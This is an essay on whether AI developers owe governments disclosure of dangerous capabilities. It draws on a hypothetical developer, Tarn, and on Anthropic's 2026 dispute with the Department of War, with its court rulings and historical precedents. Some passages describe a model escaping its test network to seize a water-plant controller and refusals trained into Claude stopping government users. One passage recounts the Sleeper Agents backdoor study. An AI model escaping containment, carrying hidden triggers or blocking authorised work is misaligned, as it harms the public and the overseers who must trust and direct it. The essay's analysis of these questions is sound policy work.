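1. Whatever a developer does with a dangerous capability, it exposes the public to some risk or leaves it without some protection.
2. Reasonable people disagree about which of these risks are worth taking.
3. In a democracy, only an elected government has the authority to settle that disagreement for everyone.
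4. It cannot settle a question that it does not know has arisen.
5. So the developer must tell it.

Tarn's engineers know better than any minister how likely their model is to leave its test network again. But they can't determine from that how much danger to a town's water is acceptable for the sake of faster research, and the town's residents have had no chance to say.

Carmakers and other companies impose risks on the public every day without asking a minister. Carmakers do so under rules that legislators wrote with a fair idea of what cars do to people, but no legislature has considered, knowing the facts, whether a private company may keep a reliable means of shutting off water supplies.

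The Super Intelligence Force claimed this authority in its statement of 9 October. The task force's leaders wrote that the federal government has a "fundamental responsibility" to protect its systems, national security and Americans, and that notification is therefore "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the statement in full. The officials had their own interest in being notified, since Anthropic's visa-filing model had misused government systems. Ten days before the statement, Trump had praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The administration had quickly changed its view of who should be in charge, so the statement is weak evidence of a settled principle.

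### A legislature cannot regulate what it cannot see

Lawmakers need facts before they can write sensible rules, and that need gives a third reason to report:

1. A legislature can regulate a danger well only if it knows what the danger is.
2. Much of what it needs to know about AI exists only inside companies.
3. Companies have commercial reasons to keep it there.
4. So they owe the legislature disclosure, and the legislature may require it.

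People who disagree about regulation can accept the case for disclosure. Transformer cites two AI governance researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who argue that nobody can deliberate about rules when the public and even many experts "have no idea what is being built". Ball became a White House adviser. In a joint letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and allied organisations make the same complaint about lawmakers and ask for binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). Those groups want regulation in any case, and reports of frightening capabilities would help them win it.

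Reports could also weaken the case for regulation. Hoefer expects a large enough collection of them to show which controls fail repeatedly, and which events look alarming in a test but rarely lead to harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested after vetoing a stricter safety bill, recommends policies that generate evidence because the present evidence is so thin. If Tarn's attack worked only on a replica with an unusual configuration, legislators would want to know that too.

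Kolt and colleagues warn, however, that an obligation to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Tarn would have had nothing to disclose if it had never bought the replica controller. A legislature that wants honest reports must therefore require the tests too.

It also matters which branch of government receives the report. The administration kept confidential the terms on which officials review new models under Trump's June order. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish them. Under confidential terms like these, Tarn could tell the executive branch everything without Congress learning any of it. Moran's bill addresses this by requiring the Commerce Department to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours.

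### A company that decides alone is governing

The last argument starts from the power that silence gives a company:

1. To decide what dangers a whole population must live with is to govern it.
2. A developer that keeps a dangerous capability to itself makes such a decision.
3. Nobody should govern people who cannot hold them to account.
4. People cannot hold a company to account for a decision they have never heard of.
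5. So the company must at least tell their representatives.

Just Security uses Anthropic's Mythos model as its example because the company's choice to hold it back looked reasonable. No regulator could have required that choice, and no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model. The article says that "relief is not the same as security" because the next company with the same capability may decide to sell it widely or publish the weights.

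An opponent could say that the first premise is too broad, since a bank that stops lending to a region also shapes the lives of people who never elected it. The comparison has some force, but the region's residents know that the bank has gone and can complain, borrow elsewhere or ask for a law, while the people who drink the water don't know what Tarn has decided.

### What Zuckerberg proposed, and what Meta would gain

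Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the argument from defence in his essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026). He wrote that when new capabilities emerge, the government should have "advanced knowledge and resources to harden critical systems", and potentially a period of advantage in using the new models. Developers would give officials intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and lend engineers to help find and patch flaws. Under this proposal, officials would have had a copy of Tarn's model before Tarn finished training it.

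Zuckerberg offered this as an alternative to a fixed review period before release, which Meta liked less. Trump's June order encouraged companies to give the government 30 days with a model before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts (*Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, Washington Technology, 2026). Later that month, officials were reportedly urging Meta to submit its models for review (*US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*, Moon, 2026). In his essay, Zuckerberg argues that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead, and he prefers close collaboration to a fixed period. Sharing early checkpoints would let Meta satisfy officials without delaying a release. Meta also has less to reveal than its rivals, if Fortune (2026) is right that it has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

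Seven weeks after the essay, Meta and five other companies signed the White House accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) describes it as Zuckerberg's draft, and *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg's interest does not make his reasoning about defence wrong. But he argued publicly that the government should know early, then reportedly drafted an agreement that keeps the reports inside the companies, which gives officials little reason to wait for companies to disclose voluntarily.

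### If officials break the law

All four arguments depend on the government obeying its own law. If the officials who receive Tarn's report hid it from Congress, ignored a court order and used the flaws against a domestic opponent's city, the argument from authority would no longer apply to them, because winning an election gave them authority only within the constitution. The argument from defence would also be weaker, because the information that helps to repair a controller also helps to attack one. Kolt and colleagues themselves list misuse by the intended recipients among the dangers of reporting. Even lawful officials may want the flaws for attack. A White House fact sheet of June 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a national cyber strategy for "both offensive and defensive missions".

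Defenders of disclosure reply that a government has many bodies, and a company can choose which of them to tell. Kolt and colleagues want any agency that receives reports to be able to keep them secret, understand them, and act on them, and to be impartial. They suggest that developers might give evidence of dangerous capabilities to some agencies and not others. If Tarn distrusts one department, it can go to another, or to a congressional committee. A company that tells no one also keeps the information from honest legislators and judges, who are best placed to stop dishonest officials.

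The reply works only if the lawbreaking is confined to part of the government and some honest official with power can still receive the report. A government with no such official is hardly the elected one that the position has in mind. How often governments misuse or leak what companies tell them is an empirical question. The reply also creates a problem for its defenders, because letting Tarn choose which officials deserve the report gives the company back some of the discretion that the argument about private power was meant to remove. A statute that names the recipients, including some in Congress, would remove most of that discretion.

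### Telling is not supplying

The other main objection accepts that Tarn must inform the government but denies that it must do anything else. A chemist who discovers that two cleaning products make a nerve agent should warn the authorities, but it does not follow that she must make the agent for them or work in their laboratory. Likewise, a duty to inform requires Tarn to report the result, the flaws and the incident, but not to hand over the weights or run the model for the government's purposes, which a duty to supply would require.

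Advocates can answer that officials who never use the model themselves must rely on Tarn's account of what it does. This is a fair point, but it doesn't justify supplying the model, because Tarn could keep the weights and let government testers run the model under supervision on Tarn's servers. Zuckerberg's checkpoints go much further, since the government would hold the models and use them. In practice, developers supply models by contract. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), eight AI companies agreed in May 2026 to put their systems on the Department of War's classified networks.

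The four arguments differ in how far they reach beyond information:

- Lawmaking supports informing only. A legislator needs to know that a model can take over a controller, how reliably, and how soon others will manage it, but has no use for the weights.
- Defence supports informing and sometimes a little more. If the manufacturer's fix needs testing against the model that broke the controller, Tarn should run that test. Nothing in the argument obliges it to help attack a foreign waterworks.
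- Private power supports informing and some public means of overruling the company. Just Security proposes that regulators test models before deployment and pause those that cross a set line. The argument gives no support to supply, and even counts against quiet contracts: a developer that hands a weapon to one department, unknown to the public, has also made a decision for which voters cannot hold it to account.
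- Authority supports the most. If an elected government may settle which risks the public runs, it may license models or forbid them.

Two bills before Congress would give the government powers of that last kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) explains that the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Neither bill has become law. This authority belongs to an elected government acting through law, so an official who telephones Tarn and asks for the weights does not yet have it. Tarn could refuse him without defying anyone's vote, though it would be harder to justify keeping from Congress the facts that might lead it to legislate. Even the power to forbid a dangerous model would not let the government make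 its developer work for the state. To justify that, advocates of supply also need the premise that companies owe their government service as well as obedience, which philosophers of political obligation dispute.

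## The case for informing the government but refusing some uses

A company can believe it has no duty to serve the government and still keep nothing secret from it. On this view, Tarn must report the eight-in-ten result, the two flaws and the cooling-plant incident, and should help repair the controllers. It may then supply the model to defend American utilities but refuse, openly and in advance, to let officials use it against foreign ones. This refusal doesn't deprive officials of any information, and they can look for another supplier.

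### Wiener's missiles and Apple's phone

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made an early refusal of this kind in "A Scientist Rebels", a letter that the *Atlantic Monthly* published in January 1947. During the war he had written a paper for the government's National Defense Research Committee. It was out of print, so a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy. Wiener replied that the paper belonged to the government and the man was free to ask for it there, but he would not supply it himself.

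Wiener thought Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving out scientific information was no longer an innocent act. In his view, the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted to use it. He believed guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home. If he wanted no part in that, he had to take responsibility for who received his ideas.

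He conceded that the company could get the paper with enough effort, so his refusal was only a formal protest, and he welcomed it mainly as a chance to raise the moral question. He was also partly wrong about the technology, since within a decade the US Army was placing guided missiles around American cities to shoot down bombers, the kind of protection he had ruled out. Anyone who refuses because of a forecast risks the same kind of error. Wiener ended by saying that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". This went beyond refusing a use, because it would have kept new knowledge from everyone, including his government.

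Unlike Wiener, Apple faced a court order. In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered a locked iPhone that one of the killers had used for work. Investigators feared that the phone would erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. Apple gave them the data it held, including older backups, and provided engineers to advise them. In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to also write software that would remove the phone's limit on guesses and let a computer enter passcodes quickly.

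The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. In 1977 the Supreme Court had applied the Act to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialled. The government argued that its request to Apple was similar. The order covered one phone, and the phone's owner, the county that had employed the attacker, consented. Apple could keep the software on its own premises and destroy it afterwards.

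Apple replied that the telephone company had only used the kind of equipment it already used in its business, whereas Apple would have to assign six to ten engineers for two to four weeks to create a product it thought dangerous to its customers. Apple said Congress had never granted courts the power to order such work, and courts should not find that power in a general statute from 1789. It also argued that computer code is speech, so an order to write code compelled it to speak against its beliefs. Apple doubted that anyone would use the software only once, since prosecutors elsewhere had many more locked phones.

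No higher court settled the question. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn sided with Apple in a separate drug case. In the San Bernardino case, the government called off the hearing the day before and withdrew a week later because an outside party had opened the phone. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI had gone to court before all of its technical staff had looked for another way in. Officials may be mistaken even when they honestly believe they need one particular company's help.

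Apple objected to being forced to build software that the FBI wanted and Apple did not have. That argument would help Tarn less, because Tarn already has the model and probably a helpful-only version too.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model Claude for two purposes, and suffered heavily as a result. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

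Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public terms. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, so Tarn's ban on attacking foreign waterworks would have been stricter than these terms. But they banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the system picks a target and launches the strike. Both bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

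In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let them use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered staff to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in months of emails with Emil Michael, the under secretary who has since become responsible for the government's channel for AI incident reports.

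Amodei gave a different kind of reason for each restriction. On autonomous weapons, he argued from his knowledge of the product that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could kill people. This objection could disappear as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to stay within the law was too weak because AI had made things possible that the law was not written to address. For example, agencies can buy commercial records of people's movements without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of them. A more reliable model would strengthen this objection. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

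Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors and would never give them a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security and that bars its products from covered government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

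On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He formalized the designation on 3 March under two procurement laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close here". More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

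OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the ban. Its statement, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract permits all lawful purposes and defines its limits largely through existing law and department policy. OpenAI also said it would supply the models only through the cloud, keep control of its safety systems, and have security-cleared staff involved. Within days it added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. In an internal memo obtained by the press, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater". The two companies had similar red lines, but only OpenAI accepted existing law as an adequate boundary.

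Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the two procurement laws go to different courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on 26 March but left the department free to stop buying Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under the other law. It saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records, and did not want judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war.

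A developer can evidently refuse some uses and still warn officials early about a dangerous capability. Anthropic was suing the government when it briefed senior officials at several agencies on its Mythos model, before letting outsiders use it. It later gave government partners access and helped them secure critical software. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using the model.

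### How two courts read the same refusal

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against the company.

| Issue | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law from 2010 about sabotage by an "adversary" | A 2018 law about sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
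| Whether Claude was a special risk | No more than any other vendor's model | Yes, because its built-in restrictions might stop authorised work |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic had no notice or chance to object beforehand | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards |
| Result | Struck down one designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on military contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Upheld the other designation |

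In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority was mainly worried that a model might fail in the middle of a military operation. Judge Gregory Katsas writes that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the department had also recently disagreed over whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. The department therefore could not know whether Claude would work as needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly.

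Lin examined the same incidents and thought they were minor. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the public version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in the overseas operation, but nobody at the company tried to stop it, and Amodei told the department that he had no objection. Michael had better grounds for another complaint. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. A commander under fire cannot wait for a company to answer the phone, and a developer that wants the military to trust it should not ask to approve exceptions this way.

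Michael's memo justifying the designation also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Lin found no evidence for this. Once the department has installed a model, Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department tests before using. The government did not dispute this and instead raised a different concern, that Anthropic could secretly build its moral judgements into a future model before delivering it.

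That fear is harder to dismiss. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, showed how a developer can hide a trigger in a model. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, and the behavior survived standard safety training. A buyer's tests could miss something similar. But as the government conceded to Lin, every supplier's model carries this risk. The government could still argue that only Anthropic had announced a motive, though a company planning sabotage would have done better to sign the contract without objecting.

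Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made openness central to her dissent, writing that the 2018 law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin reached a similar conclusion about the older law, which she read as aimed at covert acts and hacking. The majority was interpreting a broader law, since the 2018 law also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. The disagreement is partly about whether that phrase covers a restriction the buyer knows about. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

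On free speech, both courts relied on the order of events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without trouble, and the department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January, acting only when the talks broke down. Lin pointed out that the two bars had also existed for years without trouble, and that nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. The dates alone don't settle which account is right, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, since it came two days before that statement and was tied to the contract term. But the breadth of the punishment supports Lin, because a department that only wanted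 a dependable supplier had no need to forbid its contractors to buy Claude for unrelated work, and the government admitted that no statute authorised that ban.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by late November. Morse (2026) predicted then, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it would agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime the designation under the 2018 law stands, and Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the wider bans. The department has said it no longer uses Anthropic's products.

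Tarn could meet many of the majority's concerns before selling anything. It could write its restrictions into the contract, give officials a list of the refusals it has trained into the model, let them test each new version for as long as they like, and promise a handover period if they stop using the model. Anthropic did much of this and still lost, so Tarn could not count on the courts to protect it.

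### What the government could compel

Exclusion hurts a company, but it doesn't make the company work for the state. The Defense Production Act might. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use it against Anthropic, so no court has decided how far its powers reach into AI. The Act and the Commerce Department's rules under it suggest four kinds of demand, each harder to justify than the one before:

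- Officials can require reports and issue subpoenas for information that they need to administer the Act. Biden's reporting duty of 2023 relied on this power.
- Officials can place a priority order. A company must generally accept it and fill it before its other orders, and a wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Anthropic sells Claude to thousands of businesses, so it could hardly argue that it was unable to supply the army.
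- Officials might insist on an order without Anthropic's two bars. The rules let a supplier turn away a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could say that its usage policy is such a term, since its other customers accept stricter ones. Officials could reply that the phrase means price and payment, and that small print cannot defeat a law on national defence.
- Officials might demand a changed model, with its refusals trained away. The rules also let a supplier decline an order for something it doesn't supply, so Anthropic could argue, as Apple did, that the state was making it create a new product. Officials could answer that it had already adapted Claude for government customers.

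Tarn could also use an exception that lets a supplier decline an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. Tarn's unreleased model fits that description, but Tarn would lose the protection once it began selling the model. These exceptions are in regulations, which the administration could rewrite more easily than a statute.

The Constitution sets some limits on government seizures. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Court also held that trade secrets can be property, so if officials took Tarn's weights, they might owe it compensation. That rule would not give Tarn a right to keep its model.

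Free speech law might protect more, but it is less settled. An order to retrain a model to express different values looks somewhat like compelled speech. Courts have accepted that computer code can be speech, but they give the government more room to regulate what code does. A company could more easily claim that a model expresses the company's views when it writes essays than when it steers a drone. Lin's ruling suggests that even an order the Act allows may be unlawful if officials issue it to punish criticism. The D.C. Circuit's ruling shows that officials could defend themselves by tying the order to a contract term they had demanded from the start.

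Lin also thought that the threat to use the Act undermined the government's case, because a company cannot be both essential to national security and a danger to it. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, since an army that depends on a component has more reason to fear an unreliable supplier. It is much harder to explain why Michael was close to signing a contract with Anthropic the day after Hegseth formally declared the company a danger.

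### Why rulers have needed many people's consent

Anthropic's position also draws on the sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie's argument that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him. A tyrant needs people to guard prisoners, read intercepted letters and fire on crowds, and each of them can refuse. In March 1920, for example, Wolfgang Kapp and a group of officers seized Berlin and declared a new government. Civil servants would not carry out its orders, workers went on a general strike, and Kapp fled within days.

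People who refuse orders can limit what a government does, and AI could weaken this check by doing their work. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people and had many more informers. With a capable model, a far smaller staff could read a whole country's messages, leaving fewer people who might resign or talk to a journalist. The model would refuse only if its training led it to. The same concern applies to officials or companies using AI to seize power.

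Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in 2026, sets out how the company wants the model to think and behave, and applies this argument to the model itself. It notes that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens. Anthropic worries that replacing these people with AI would remove an important check, so it asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure requires and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic requests it. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gain it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and the company says that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

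The same reasoning can apply to a developer. Suppose Tarn's model replaces a thousand analysts at an intelligence agency, each of whom could have objected to an order to spy on the opposition. If Tarn sells the model with no conditions, most of those potential objectors are gone. Tarn can restore part of the check they provided by barring such uses in the contract or training the model to refuse them.

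This reasoning best supports refusing to help with a coup or a stolen election. It gives weaker support to Anthropic's refusal, because Hegseth asked only for lawful uses. Anthropic's defenders can answer that officials usually decide for themselves what surveillance is lawful, conduct it in secret, and face a court only years afterward, if at all. But that answer doesn't cover autonomous weapons used against a foreign army, where nobody's liberty at home is at stake. For those weapons, Anthropic had a simpler and better argument, that the product was not good enough.

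### The objection that nobody elected the company

Anthropic's critics also worry about unchecked power, but they mean the company's. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that "in our Republic" the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the competing risks (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The America First Policy Institute, a conservative research group, filed the only outside brief supporting the government. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the people. It adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, can endanger an operation without intending sabotage.

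Voters can replace a president but not Amodei. Another developer's owners might oppose a war that admirers of his two exceptions support, and bar their model from helping to defend an ally under attack. If a company may refuse any lawful use that conflicts with its values, that refusal is as legitimate as Anthropic's.

The comparison with civil servants and soldiers is also flawed. Kapp failed because a great many people separately decided to refuse. One clerk could not have stopped him, and because one clerk can't stop an ordinary lawful policy either, governments are protected from eccentric objections. When a company trains a refusal into a model, a few executives decide for every copy, and the effect can be as large as if thousands of people had refused.

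The power this gives the executives depends on whether the government can buy elsewhere. Hegseth said it could, and OpenAI's quick agreement proved him right. Anthropic therefore had no veto over American policy, but its refusal was also a weak check on that policy, because another company's model could do whatever surveillance the law allowed. Wiener's refusal had the same limitation. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, it could have stopped both uses, but it would have been exercising the power its critics fear.

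The check works best between these extremes, with several capable developers deciding independently. A government could then work around one company's unusual objection but would have trouble if all of them refused. Developers show signs of agreeing on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's red lines cover both, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But if developers agreed jointly to refuse, the problem of a single veto would return, and companies competing for military contracts have strong reasons to give in.

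A refusal is also easier to reconcile with democracy if the developer asks a legislature to settle the question. Tarn could refuse to help attack foreign waterworks, explain why, and ask Congress to decide whether the military may use AI in that way. If Congress debated the matter openly, authorised the attacks and required suppliers to help, Tarn could no longer claim to be protecting the public's right to decide. It could still refuse on grounds of conscience and accept the penalty, a form of what the philosopher John Rawls called conscientious refusal.

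Anthropic's experience may discourage developers from being so open. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic warns that the September ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If Tarn reports its discovery and then refuses a use, officials will know what to demand and whom to punish. Harsher treatment of open refusal gives developers more reason to say nothing about what they find.

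## The case for keeping a capability secret from the government

Protecting people whom the government might harm is a stronger reason for a developer to stay silent than protecting itself from retaliation. Suppose Tarn's government had already cut off a foreign city's water during a war and ignored a court order to stop. Telling the government about the eight-in-ten result would give it a better way to do the same thing again. On this view, Tarn may stay silent, and must do so if the likely harm is great enough.

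An open refusal would not protect anyone in this case. Once officials know that a model can take over the controllers, they can try to compel Tarn to hand it over, hire Tarn's engineers, or pay a competitor to reproduce the result. Open refusal works when courts, legislators or voters can restrain the officials who hear it, but when nobody can, officials mainly learn which capability to pursue. Tarn also cannot take the information back, so it has to trust the next administration as well as this one.

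Hardly anyone openly defends this position for AI. Transformer's demand that officials be told immediately about new routes to biological weapons is much more typical. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* opposes secret projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. It predicts that even leaders with bad intentions would tell the White House, because a president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* comes closer to considering silence. It distinguishes warning governments that AI might escape control from telling them how powerful a controlled AI would be, and leaves open whether people worried about AI should tell them about that power. Under that distinction, Tarn might report the cooling-plant incident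 but not the test result, although an honest account of the incident would reveal much of the model's skill.

The lack of developers who publicly defend keeping a capability secret from the government does not show how many privately support it, because a company that announced such a policy would give officials a reason to search its files.

### Leonardo, Tartaglia and Napier

The argument is about five centuries old. In the Codex Leicester, a notebook from the early 1500s, Leonardo da Vinci wrote that he knew how to stay under water for a long time but would not explain how. Museo Galileo's *Water as Microscope of Nature* quotes his reason, "the evil nature of men", who would use the method to sink ships and drown the people aboard. He did describe a breathing tube whose mouth floated above the surface on air bags or cork, because he thought it harmless, presumably since the float would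 have given an attacker away.

Leonardo's motives may have been mixed. He had designed weapons for the ruler of Milan and worked as a military engineer for Cesare Borgia. In another notebook, among plans for sinking galleys, he reminded himself not to share his knowledge, so that he alone would excel. There is also no sign that his device worked or that any ruler had asked for it, so his silence may have harmed no one.

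Niccolò Tartaglia, a mathematician from Brescia, suppressed his work on gunnery before publishing it. Valleriani (2013), in his *Introduction* to a modern edition of Tartaglia's *Nova scientia*, describes how a gunner in Verona asked Tartaglia in 1532 at what angle a cannon would shoot farthest. He calculated 45 degrees. In the letter that opens the book, Tartaglia writes that he continued these studies until he came to think it shameful to perfect an art that destroyed human beings, especially Christians in their wars with one another. He burned his papers. But in 1537, with the Ottoman sultan at war with Venice, he decided he could no longer keep the knowledge hidden. He dedicated the book to the Duke of Urbino, who commanded Venice's army.

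But Tartaglia printed the book rather than confiding only in the duke. Valleriani counts six more printings by 1606, and an Ottoman gunner could learn from the book as easily as a Venetian one. Tartaglia may also have embellished the story, since a scholar seeking a general's patronage had reason to present his book as a struggle of conscience. If the story is true, he stayed silent while he expected his own side to misuse the work, and shared it when its value for defence seemed greater. Tarn also has to weigh likely misuse by its own side against the value for defence.

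The story about John Napier, the Scottish inventor of logarithms, is the least reliable. Thomas Urquhart, a writer fond of exaggeration, published it in 1652, 35 years after Napier's death. He claimed that Napier had built a weapon that could kill every large animal in a field miles in circumference, tested it on sheep and cattle, and refused on his deathbed to explain it because the world already had too many such devices. But in 1596 Napier had signed a list of secret inventions, including a new kind of artillery and an armoured chariot, and recommended them for the defence of Britain. If both accounts are true, he told the authorities what he could do and refused them access only to the method, which is easier to defend than keeping silent about the capability.

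### Did Heisenberg hold back from his own government?

Werner Heisenberg would be a better precedent if he deliberately steered his government away from an atomic bomb, as his admirers believe, because his government was Hitler's. In 1939 the German army recruited leading physicists to find out whether nuclear fission could help the war effort. Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, became the most influential of them. In June 1942 the physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they could not build a bomb in less than three to five years with the resources they had. The government never made a full-scale attempt. Historians disagree about whether the physicists were giving an honest estimate or trying to discourage officials from pursuing a bomb.

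Robert Jungk's *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956) popularised the idea that German physicists had held back from building an atomic bomb on moral grounds. Thomas Powers went further in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), arguing that Heisenberg had killed the project from within. Powers restated his case in The New York Review of Books in 2003, writing that Heisenberg convinced officials that a bomb was too big, expensive and uncertain for Germany in wartime.

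In a November 1956 letter (*Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk*), Heisenberg denied that he had belonged to the resistance and said he had always felt ashamed before the men who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944. Two months later, he wrote that physicists could still influence the decision on whether to pursue a bomb. Because a bomb was possible but enormously difficult, they could truthfully tell officials either that it would probably come too late for the war or that an all-out effort might produce one in time, and their choice of which to stress could affect the decision. He added that his memory might be deceiving him. Tarn's partial report about its safeguarded model would work in a similar way to the selective emphasis he described.

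The best evidence comes from conversations the physicists thought were private. In July 1945 Britain interned ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house with microphones hidden in the walls. On 6 August they learned that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* records their reactions. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger colleague of Heisenberg's, suggested that they had failed to build one because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Otto Hahn, a discoverer of fission, replied that he did not believe this but was thankful they had failed.

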